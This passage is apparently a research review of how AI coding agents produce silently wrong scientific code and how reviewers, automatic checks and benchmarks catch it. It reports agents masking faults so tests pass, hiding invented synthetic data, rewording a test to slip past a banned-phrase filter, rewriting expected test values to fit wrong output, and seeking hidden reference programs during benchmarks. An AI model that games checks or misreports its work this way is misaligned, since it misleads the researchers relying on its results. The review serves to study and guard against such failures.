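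These runs don't support the idea that agents start inventing answers after many failed attempts. Where a fault persisted, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Part of the difference comes from how the runs were grouped, because partial data never look like a failure and all runs with partial data therefore fall into the second group. Still, the main danger here was that an agent would not notice the fault at all, and a higher limit on attempts would not have prevented that.

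Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger model to supervise the agents, and code that checks the final answer against the tools' outputs. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. One of the code checks recomputes totals from the rows the agent retrieved, so it would accept the 32,000 dollars, which is the sum of those rows.

### An illustrative calculation

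Even a small rate of masking adds up over repeated attempts. The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a program has one fault that makes it crash. In each round, the agent fixes the fault with probability 0.30, masks it with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves the program crashing. The chance that it still crashes after n rounds is 0.65ⁿ, and the chance that the agent has masked the fault by then is

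(0.05 / 0.35) × (1 − 0.65ⁿ).

| Rounds allowed | Fixed | Masked | Still crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 10.4% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 84.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |

Among programs that pass, the share with a masked fault is 0.05/0.35, or one in seven, however many repair rounds are allowed. But more rounds turn more crashing programs into passing ones, so programs with masked faults rise from about 10% of all runs after three rounds to 14% after ten. By the tenth round, nearly all the remaining failures are masked faults, which, unlike crashes, go unseen. Cutting the masking rate to 0.01 would reduce the share of passing programs with a masked fault to one in 31.

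The share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant only if every fault is equally hard to fix. Suppose instead that half the faults are easy, with a 0.50 chance of a fix in each round, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.10. The average chance of a fix in the first round is still 0.30, and the chance of masking stays at 0.05. The easy faults soon disappear, and the agent spends the later rounds on hard ones, which it masks half as often as it fixes. The share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 14% after one round to 16% after three and 20% after ten. A program that passes for the first time in round ten has about a one in three chance of being wrong. Reporting how many rounds each program needed would therefore help reviewers start with the ones that needed the most.

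### Evidence that agents mask faults

The best count of masked repairs comes from computer security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked seven agent systems to write secure versions of unsafe code in 150 tasks. Automatic tools flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable runs because the code passed the syntax and functional checks but appeared to contain a security flaw. Manual review confirmed 170 of these, or 16.5% of the usable runs.

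In 82 of the 170 cases the agent left out a necessary protection, in 36 it added one that was too weak, and in 52 it introduced a new flaw. The most common pattern was an unsafe call that remained after the repair, often with cosmetic changes around it. In one example, the original program built a system command from a user's input and ran it. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input, but kept the call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

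This is close to masking in research code, but the 16.5% doesn't estimate how often masking happens there. Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and they counted security flaws, which need not affect a scientific result. In many of the cases, a reviewing agent had approved the code. Such reviews can therefore fail, but we can't tell how often from these cases, because a flaw that a reviewer caught would not be among the 170.

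When Jiang and colleagues removed parts of RepLLM's memory, it produced examples of masking that are closer to research. One version wrote a script that reported success after checking only that an output folder existed. Another replaced the component that reads network configurations with a stand-in and produced empty summaries. In a third, the program failed to read the configurations and treated the failure as success. These cases show what masking looks like in rebuilt research software, but they give little evidence of how often it happens, because the researchers weakened the system on purpose.

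Yang, Liu and Xu studied invented data in SciIntegrity-Bench, which Zhou summarises. They gave seven models research tasks with empty or insufficient data. When the instructions forbade reporting a failure, 57.1% of runs involved synthetic data, and in 20.6% of all runs the model used it without saying so. When the instructions allowed models to report failure, the share of runs with undisclosed synthetic data fell to 3.2%, but 55.6% of runs still involved synthetic data.

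Permission to fail therefore changed what the models disclosed much more than what they did. Disclosure is still a large benefit, because a researcher can discard a result labelled as synthetic, but the benefit depends on where the label appears. The masked hospital-stay script has a code comment about "representative data" but prints its number without that warning, and another program could copy the number straight into a paper.

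Zhou's own system guards against invented data by automatically rejecting new code that contains any of 35 phrases that often accompany such data. In one case, an agent wrote a test that created two small artificial datasets, one with a changing signal and one with a constant signal, to see whether a new tool could tell them apart. The test was reasonable, although the supervising agent had earlier ruled that tests must never generate data. The check rejected the file because it contained the word "synthetic". The agent reworded the text and the file passed, although the test still generated the same data.

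## Experiments with known defects

A single case, such as the reworded test that got past the word filter in Zhou's astrophysics system, can't show how often a check is wrong. To measure that, researchers need work whose faults are known beforehand. They can plant defects in sound work or collect documented errors, then count how many the checks miss. They also have to run sound work through the same checks and count how often it is wrongly rejected, because a check could catch every defect by rejecting everything.

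The reason for a rejection also matters, because a reviewer that rejects a file with a sign error over a variable name has missed the sign error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can both identify and locate an error in a scientific paper.

### Seven checks and a reviewer

Zhou knew of no established benchmark for checks on AI-written scientific code and built one. The system under test analyses data from a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays. When its agents need an analysis tool that doesn't exist, a coding agent writes the tool and its tests and submits both. The submission goes through seven automatic checks:

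1. **Determinism.** A science tool needs a test that runs it twice on real data and compares the outputs. The system also runs every test twice and requires the same outcome.
2. **Tests.** The changed test files must pass, with at least one passing test.
3. **Banned phrases.** The text must contain none of the phrases on the system's list of 35.
4. **Invented data.** The system rejects placeholder functions and added binary data. It reports random-number generators and typed-in arrays to the reviewer.
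5. **Syntax.** The Python files must parse.
6. **Structure.** The tool needs a description for the agents and a test file, and the changes must stay within permitted folders.
7. **Provenance.** When the tests call a tool, the numbers it returns must appear in the output that the system records.

The masked repair of the hospital-stay script would fail the third check because a comment contains "representative data", one of the 35 phrases the check scans for. Without that comment, the script would pass the third check, but the fourth would still point the reviewer to the random-number generator.

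The reviewer is a language model. It receives the coding agent's instructions, the code changes and the results of the automatic checks, and judges whether the code follows the instructions and whether the tests are adequate. Zhou uses a model from a different provider than the coding agent's, because language models tend to favour their own output and related models may miss the same errors. The reviewer also keeps no memory between submissions, because review agents are more likely to accept vulnerable code when told it was approved earlier. Agents can use a tool once it passes both stages, and a person decides later whether to add it to the trusted version of the toolkit.

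### Which defects got through

Zhou planted 65 defects, one at a time, in copies of the toolkit and ran the checks on each copy. Another 69 changes without planted defects served as controls. The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
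| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's test exposes | 4 | 4 | – | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tool's test misses | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limit, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
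| **Total** | **65** | **18** | **46** | **1** |

The two rows of wrong results are the most informative about silent errors. Zhou planted four errors: an angle with its sign flipped, degrees confused with radians, calibration data from the wrong period, and bin edges shifted by half a bin. Each was planted twice, once with a test that exposed it and once with a test that didn't. The automatic checks stopped all four when the test exposed the error and none when it didn't. Catching these errors therefore depended on the tests that came with the code, which the coding agent writes in normal use.

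The one defect the reviewer accepted was a test that checks nothing. Zhou doesn't describe it further, but tests in this class contain no assertions, cannot fail, or are skipped. Such a test doesn't make the tool's output wrong, but it could let a later fault in the tool go unnoticed. Zhou repeated the experiment twice, each time with one automatic check switched off, and both times the reviewer rejected the package it had earlier accepted. The miss therefore looks more like variation between verdicts than a consistent failure to detect this defect.

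When either the tests or the scan for invented data was switched off in those repeats, the reviewer caught everything that the missing check would have stopped. With the reviewer switched off, 46 of the 65 defects entered the toolkit. The automatic checks still save money because they reject a faulty file before anyone pays for a review, and their reasons for rejecting it don't depend on a model's judgement.

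The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, all of which had passed the automatic checks. Its stated reasons suggest that it did not catch so many defects simply by rejecting most things. Another language model read those reasons and found that the reviewer had named the planted defect in 44 of its 46 rejections of defective code. Most of its objections to the controls also pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so calling those 40 rejections false is a little harsh.

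Zhou then compared eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most controls, and they sometimes changed their verdict when Zhou resubmitted the same sound package. Choosing a reviewer therefore involves a trade-off between catching defects and accepting sound work, and GPT-5.6 Sol is at the strict end.

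### A hundred submissions

The table applies Zhou's rates to a hypothetical batch of 100 submissions to this system, ten of them defective. The lenient reviewer in the last column is also hypothetical and combines the lowest detection rate among the eight models with the lowest false rejection rate. The two rates may come from different models.

| After one submission each | Automatic checks only | With GPT-5.6 Sol | With a lenient reviewer |
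|---|---|---|---|
| Defective submissions accepted (of 10) | 7.2 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Correct submissions rejected (of 90) | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Share of accepted submissions that are defective | 7.4% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

The strict reviewer accepts about 0.15 defects per 100 submissions, or one in 650, but about 88% of its rejections are of correct work. A person who had to read every rejection would soon stop taking them seriously, but an agent doesn't tire of them, so strictness does less harm here than it would in a tool for people. The figure of 0.15 is uncertain because it rests on a single miss in 65. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, which would mean 0.8 accepted defects per 100 submissions.

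The coding agent normally revises a rejected tool and resubmits it, up to a limit of five submissions. If verdicts on a correct tool were independent and the agent changed nothing, the chance of five rejections in a row would be (40/69)⁵, or 6.5%, so about six of the 90 correct tools would never be accepted. In practice the agent responds to the objections. Zhou had four different coding models write the same tool in 25 separate trials, and 21 ended with an accepted tool, after roughly two or three reviewer rejections on average. The median cost of a trial ranged from $6.50 to $82, depending on the coding model.

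Repeated attempts also make faulty code more likely to be accepted. If each review misses one defect in 47, an agent that resubmitted the same faulty file five times would have about a 10% chance of getting it accepted, again assuming independent verdicts. This should rarely happen when the reviewer names the defect and the agent fixes it.

The agent that leads the analysis can also dispute a rejection it considers unfounded. The reviewer then looks at the same submission again, together with its own verdict and the lead agent's reply. Some form of appeal is necessary when more than half of correct changes fail at first. But it weakens the protection that Zhou gained by removing the reviewer's memory, because the reviewer now reads an argument for approval from an agent that needs the tool. The catch rates come from reviews without a dispute, so they don't measure how often a persuasive argument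 gets bad code approved.

### Faults in programs that seem to work

Zhou's reviewer can reject a tool because its tests look weak, without proving that anything is wrong. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* sets a harder task. The model receives a mostly correct program that shows no failure, and must judge whether the program is faulty, find an input that makes it fail, and repair it.

Some defects appear only on inputs that a tester is unlikely to try. The function that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and almost any other year someone would think of trying. A test that exposes the error needs a century year that isn't divisible by 400, and to choose one, a tester must already suspect that the function mishandles century years.

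The benchmark has 173 faulty programs for 76 programming-contest problems, nearly all of medium or high difficulty. Salesforce tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the models knew that a program was faulty, 86.4% of their test inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of their tests exposed the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 80%. Once a model had found a suitable input, it usually worked out the correct output, so most of the difficulty was in finding an input that would make the program fail.

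When the models had to decide for themselves whether a program was faulty, they were right 71.4% of the time. In just under half of cases, they recognised the fault and also produced a test that exposed it.

Tests didn't improve the repairs either. On average, models repaired programs best when they knew only that a fault existed, worse when they had a test the same model had written earlier, and worst when they wrote a test as part of the repair. Salesforce attributes this to bad tests, which lead a model to fix something that wasn't broken. The result is different for strong models when the test does expose the fault. In those cases, GPT-5.2 Codex did 16.9 percentage points better with its own test than with one supplied from outside.

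These models are older than Zhou's reviewer, and newer ones would probably score higher. Contest problems also have exact specifications and trusted solutions, which the benchmark uses to check whether a test is right, but a model looking for faults in a new simulation has neither.

### From 21% to 99% on papers

Other experiments give the checker a paper instead of a program, which limits what it can find. A paper based on the hospital-stay script would state the usual formula for mean squared error, and nothing in the text would show that the subtraction in the code was wrong.

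*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and showed that such checkers were weak in 2025. The papers' own authors helped to confirm the errors. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors twice. Experts who read the output compared some of the models' mistakes to a student's misunderstandings.

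The low precision probably exaggerates the problem, because a benchmark of this kind counts a genuine error as a false alarm if it isn't on the list. *To Err Is Human* (2025) instead had experts judge the alarms raised by a checker built on GPT-5, which looked for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers and ignored matters of taste such as novelty. The experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%. This measures how far a reader can trust an alarm, but not how many mistakes the checker missed, because nobody knows how many the papers contained.

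The largest improvement appears in economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) developed CRED, a codebook of errors that can occur in policy evaluation (studies of what a tax, law or subsidy caused). They use it to score how many known errors an automated verifier finds. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 30% figure agrees fairly well with SPOT, so checkers of early 2025 do seem to have missed most errors.

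The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Combinations of models, mostly open-weight ones, were particularly good value.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Recall drops when a paper contains several, as a bad analysis often does. The figure is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, and CRED's precision evaluation used an older model, Codex 5.5. High recall can come with many false alarms. In Zhou's results, GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly perfect detection but also the most false rejections of any model tested. Users can't rely on the verifier's stated confidence to separate good alarms from bad ones, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found it too poorly calibrated to decide when a person can skip the review.

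A smaller experiment shows why detection counts alone can mislead. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted 33 variants of 11 flaws in one test paper. A model that checked for all the flaws in one pass found 24 variants, and one that checked for each kind separately found 29. Specific questions seem to help, and scicode-lint's design is based on the same idea. But in a comparison of models, the small Llama 3.1 8B found 31 variants and the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8 found 30. Either the test was too easy to separate them or the small model raises alarms very readily, and the counts don't show which. According to the paper, its rates describe this test set and not real papers.

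### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

False alarms matter most when a checker is run on thousands of real papers rather than a benchmark. In November 2026, Casey Handmer published an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 that listed 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined how the audit reached that number.

The audit's summary mentions about 50,000 papers, but the audit checked most of them only for signs such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and found very little. The 872 errors come from a detailed examination of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 others, which works out to 1.3 errors per paper. That rate is high enough, for a sample that includes some of the most closely read papers in a field, to raise doubts about the checker's accuracy.

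Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few entries about papers he knew. The first entry on the list was about a 2015 paper on how the share of heavy elements in galaxies relates to their mass. The audit's objection was that the simulations matched observations only if one mixed different calibrations, which are ways of converting a galaxy's light into an abundance. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, and he did not consider it an error. The audit's own correction relied heavily on one calibration, which researchers in the field generally avoid doing because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the original claim, since he had co-written a paper critical of it.

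Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own, and that the audit has so far taken up people's time instead of saving it. The criticism is convincing for the entries the experts examined, but it doesn't give an error rate for the whole list, because Torrey chose papers he already knew and looked at only a few. A random sample of 50 entries, each judged by a specialist, would give a much better estimate.

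The disputed entry also differs from most planted defects, which are clear errors such as a flipped sign. Whether "the simulations match the observations" is a fair summary depends on what the field regards as a match. A benchmark made of clear errors does little to test whether a checker leaves such judgement calls alone.

The same caution applies to economics. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 AI-written papers. In a separate exercise, several AI models reviewed 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals, and a person then looked over the serious findings. One paper in ten had a grave error. The human review may explain part of this gap, because it could have removed false alarms. The article also cites an experiment by the economist Alexis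 Akira Toda, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in a theory paper but can't yet reliably replace the judgement needed to find it.

### Whether planted defects resemble real ones

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. If a check finds p of P planted errors and also n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

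N = n × P / p.

Zhou's reviewer found 46 of 47 planted errors. If it also found ten real errors, the formula would give an estimate of about 10.2 real errors in total, so almost none would be left. The formula works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If there were ten more real errors of a kind that the reviewer never notices, the estimate would still be 10.2, but the true total would be at least 20.

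Zhou's defects are more realistic than most, because 11 of the 15 wrong results that tests missed came from faults in the system's actual work. But Zhou knew about those 11 because a reviewing model had objected to them. An error that every reviewer overlooked could not have entered the collection this way, so the perfect score on this class is partly a result of how the defects were collected. The six defects designed to evade the automatic checks create the opposite bias, making those checks look worse than they would on ordinary submissions.

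The system's real analyses give some idea of what the planted classes leave out. The system reproduced a published study of the black hole Cygnus X-1 with tools that had passed both stages, and all 14 quantities agreed with the published values within three standard errors. But all ten that measured the strength of the polarisation were too low. The system reported the offset but didn't find its cause. A related project traced it to the way the analysis weighted individual X-ray events. That weighting is a standard option in the software, so a reviewer who read only the code might well have accepted it.

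In another analysis the system compared polarisation with "hardness", the balance between high- and low-energy X-rays, and found a correlation of 0.947 across 24 observations. Gas in front of one source absorbs its low-energy X-rays and makes it look harder than it is. The two observations of that source contributed to the correlation, and the system didn't recognise the problem. The correlation holds within two sources, so the broader conclusion may still be correct. Every line of code may have been correct too, and a defect of this kind is difficult to plant in a toolkit.

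One real error was in human-written code that the system treated as correct. A helper function dropped the data from one of the satellite's three detectors and added uncertainties directly, when it should have taken the square root of the sum of their squares. Independent uncertainties of 3 and 4, for example, combine to 5, not 7. The function ran without raising an error, and the checks on new tools did not cover it. A person noticed and reported the error.

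## Experiments scored against hidden reference results

Zhou's results depend on which defects Zhou chose to plant. Other experiments study the mistakes agents make on their own. The researchers set a task for which they have a reference implementation, a trusted program whose outputs they treat as correct and hide from the agent. The agent writes and runs code, chooses its own tests and submits a final version. The researchers then run that version on their own inputs and compare its outputs with the reference outputs. Any difference too large to come from rounding is an error that the agent's own checks missed.

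### Seventeen tasks in structural mechanics

The most detailed study of this kind is *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026). It extends FEM-Bench, a benchmark named after the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. They divide the structure into small elements, approximate the movement inside each with simple formulas, and combine the elements into one large system of equations.

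The tasks include metal that deforms permanently, rubber-like materials, thin plates, interfaces that separate under load, and vibrating solids. For each task, the model receives a Python function's name and inputs and a long description of what the function must compute. Several tasks are versions of the same problem that differ in whether they supply all, some or none of the helper functions, so the 17 tasks cover only 11 distinct problems. A program passes if its output matches the reference on all of the evaluator's inputs.

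Each of fifteen models first wrote every program five times without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most programs right (87.1%), and DeepSeek V4 Flash got the fewest (32.9%). Fourteen of the models solved one mesh-building task every time, but only four of 75 attempts produced the right formulas for the Specht triangle, a finite element used for thin plates.

The same models also wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference and rejected the faulty programs that the researchers had prepared for it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored highest at programming, got 49.9%, partly because its tests scored zero on all three versions of one plate problem. GPT-5.6 Luna came third in testing with 74.3%, although barely half of its programs were correct. Writing correct code and writing tests that expose wrong code therefore seem to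 be different skills, and an agent that checks its own work needs both.

### What running the code adds

Six of the models then worked as coding agents in two set-ups. SimpleAgent, which Hamdi and colleagues wrote for the study, lets the agent only run Python in a fresh sandbox and submit. It accepts a submission only if the latest run ended with exit code 0. OpenHands, an open-source framework, also gives the agent a terminal, a web browser and files that persist between runs, and lets it delegate work to other agents. Both set-ups end a trial after two hours or two million tokens.

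The scores are meaningful only if the reference stays hidden from the agents. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so the researchers moved OpenHands into an isolated container. OpenHands still had internet access, and some agents downloaded files from FEM-Bench's public repository, which held the tasks from the earlier version of the benchmark.

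The table gives the percentage of trials that ended with a correct program.

| Model | One attempt, no execution | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the number of successes in five trials rose in 41 and fell in 12 with SimpleAgent. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 and fell in 18. Some of the falls are probably due to chance, because a model with a steady 60% success rate would do worse in a second set of five trials about 37% of the time.

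Other drops are too large to explain that way. Kimi K3 solved one version of the interface task in all five attempts without code execution, but in all five OpenHands trials it ran out of tokens and submitted nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none on a vibration task, even though it submitted a program every time.

OpenHands had a lower average than SimpleAgent because 85 of its 510 trials ended without a submission, compared with nine for SimpleAgent. Of the programs that agents submitted, 24% were wrong with OpenHands and 29% with SimpleAgent. If the unfinished trials were mostly on harder tasks, this comparison makes OpenHands look slightly better than it is. Across both set-ups, agents submitted 926 programs that they had been free to run and test, and 249 (27%) were wrong.

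### One success in three, or three in three

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and Pass^k is the chance that all k are. Hamdi and colleagues estimate both for k = 3 from five trials per task. There are ten ways to pick three trials out of five. If c of the five trials succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / 10

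Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / 10.

If three of the five trials succeed, the success rate is 60%. Pass@3 is 100%, because only two trials fail and so every group of three includes a success. Pass^3 is 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three contains all three successes.

These estimates are rough for a single task. If every attempt really had a 60% chance of success, the true values would be 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and 0.6³ = 21.6%. The estimates are correct on average over many sets of five trials, so the researchers' average over all 17 tasks is more reliable.

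Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent solved 96.5% of tasks in at least one of three runs (Pass@3) but only 77.1% in all three (Pass^3). The highest Pass^3 in either set-up was 78.8%, for the same model with OpenHands. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass^3 at about 38%, so execution made the model more likely to succeed at least once but no more consistent. Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right. The plain success rate is more relevant to a researcher who runs the agent once and uses whatever it submits.

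The gap between the two measures suggests a simple check that Hamdi and colleagues did not try, which is to compare the outputs of programs written independently for the same task. In 19.4% of groups of three attempts by Opus 5 with SimpleAgent, at least one program is right and at least one is wrong, so their outputs must differ on suitable inputs. In another 3.5%, all three are wrong. Comparing the three programs could therefore reveal about 85% of the cases in which any of them is wrong, without anyone knowing the right answer. This is a form of differential testing, and it has the usual weakness that programs with the same error agree. It also works best when the task leaves few choices open, because two sound analyses of the same data can give different numbers.

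### How the agents' own checks failed

The agent had done some checking before each of the 249 wrong submissions. To find out why the checking didn't help, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the records, drew up six categories of failure, and had three language models classify all the cases. The three models gave identical answers in only 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the shares in the table are approximate. They add up to more than 100% because a case can belong to several categories.

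| Failure | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid movements as proof that its solver was right. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
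| Code and test share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results. The program failed four of five benchmark checks. |
| Agent adjusts the test to fit | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Agent edits the code after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative total for plastic strain (permanent deformation), which can only grow. |
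| Tolerance is too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed. |

Testing finite element code on a cube can miss errors because the shape is so regular. The code usually does its calculations on a standard cube and uses a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, to convert the results to the element's real shape. If the element is itself a unit cube aligned with the axes, this matrix is the same at every point and equal to its own transpose. A program that transposes the matrix by mistake, or evaluates it at only one point, therefore gives the right answer for the cube but a wrong one for a distorted element.

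Symmetry is a weak test for a different reason. The stiffness matrix, which relates forces to movements, is a weighted sum of terms BᵀDB. D describes the material, and B contains derivatives that depend on the element's shape. Because D is symmetric in these elastic problems,

(BᵀDB)ᵀ = BᵀDᵀB = BᵀDB

for any B at all. A program with the wrong derivatives in B therefore still produces a symmetric matrix.

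Stronger models seem to avoid the careless failures but not the errors shared by code and test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best of the six, made 45 of the wrong submissions. One involved an adjusted test, one an untested edit, and none a loose tolerance. But in 14 (31%), the code and the test contained the same error, close to the 28% for the other four models. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent can test more thoroughly and still calculate every expected value from the same misreading of the task.

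The adjusted tests also give a rough measure of how often agents mask errors in scientific code, whereas the evidence from repair loops included only isolated cases. In 30 of the 926 submissions (about 3%), an agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to remove a discrepancy and then submitted wrong code.

The untested edits would be the easiest failure to prevent. Fourteen of the 15 occurred in SimpleAgent, which requires the latest run to succeed but doesn't require the agent to submit the code that ran. Comparing checksums of the submitted code and the code that last ran would catch these edits.

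### A tester that cannot read the code

Because so many tests were too narrow or shared the coder's errors, Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents. Both agents receive the task description, but neither sees the other's conversation. The coder writes the function and may run code up to three times before it must hand over a candidate. The tester can run a compiled version of the function but can't see its source, so it has to work out the expected results from the task description.

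The tester reruns its tests on every new candidate, though it may rewrite or remove them. It sends the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when it has at least one test and all its tests pass. Zhou's reviewer is also meant to be independent of the coder, but it reads the code.

One trial on a rubber-like material shows how the arrangement can work. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a first version that matched the exact solution for uniform stretching with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. The tester, GPT-6 Astra, tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then shifted every boundary point by the same distance, which should move every interior point equally, and found one point in the wrong place. Fable traced this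 to a wrong derivative and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and agreed with the hidden reference.

| Coder | Tester | Correct programs (of 85) | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None; one attempt, no execution | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None; one attempt, no execution | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
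| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

With Astra as coder, the pair achieved the highest Pass@3 and Pass^3 in the study, but Hamdi and colleagues rightly call the comparison exploratory. They did not test Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent or OpenHands, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second agent and how much from being able to run code. The two-agent set-up also changed several things at once, including the hidden source, the retained tests and the use of two different models. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same 17 tasks.

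When the roles were reversed and Astra tested Fable's work, Fable produced only one more correct program than it had without running any code. On the plate-bending task without helper functions, Astra succeeded three times out of five with or without a tester, and Fable never succeeded. The clearest gains came on tasks that the coder could already solve some of the time. A fair test would compare one agent with two using the same models and the same total budget, which Hamdi and colleagues recommend as the next step.

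### Repairing scientific software

The tasks in FEM-Bench involve writing new functions from exact descriptions, but much scientific programming involves changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks of this second kind from 98 software projects in 20 fields, with chemistry and materials science the largest. One task is to change a genomics program so that it adds up the overlaps of all the pieces of a split DNA read before applying a threshold, instead of applying the threshold to each piece separately.

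The agent can see and use some tests while it works. After it submits, a separate container runs hidden tests that vary properties such as data scale, input order and boundary conditions. These tests also check for hard-coded answers and partial repairs.

Claude Opus 5, the best of eight agents, scored 96.64% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 47.90% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 100% on the visible tests but solved only 42.02%. Passing the visible tests was therefore weak evidence that a repair was complete.

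The same Claude model solved 97.00% of the tasks in Vals AI's September 2026 ranking on *SWE-bench Verified*, which uses repairs to general software. The difference between the two scores shows that a high score on general software doesn't reliably predict success at this kind of work. It doesn't measure how much harder science is, because the scores come from different agent set-ups and the repairs in *SWE-bench Verified* have been public for years. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark based on six scientific programs, also found that agents could fix isolated bugs but had trouble preserving physical and mathematical constraints.

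Xu and colleagues sorted the failed repairs by their main cause. The first column of numbers covers 639 failures from all eight agents. The second covers 58 failures from Claude Opus 5 and omits four in which the run or its evaluation broke down.

| Cause of failure | All agents | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 28% | 24 |
| Repair of the symptom only | 15% | 2 |
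| Repair that leaves out other parts of the program | 33% | 21 |
| Repair that works only for the cases the agent saw | 24% | 11 |

Claude Opus 5 rarely fixed only the symptom of a bug. Most of its failures came from a conceptual error or from neglecting the rest of the program, and an agent could make either mistake while following every error message correctly.

Because wrong concepts cause so many failures, Xu and colleagues tested whether supplying scientific explanations would help agents solve 91 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23.08% of the tasks with the explanations and 16.48% without them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.87% with them and 36.26% without. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the explanations and 12 only without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues also found cases in which an agent relied on a supplied explanation too early and didn't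 test it.

Terminal-Bench's science edition, released in August 2026, covers whole research workflows, such as simulation, image reconstruction and model fitting. Claude Opus 5 again did best, succeeding in 30.0% of attempts at its 70 tasks. That score is low partly because the organisers admitted only tasks that the leading agents of the time could not easily solve.

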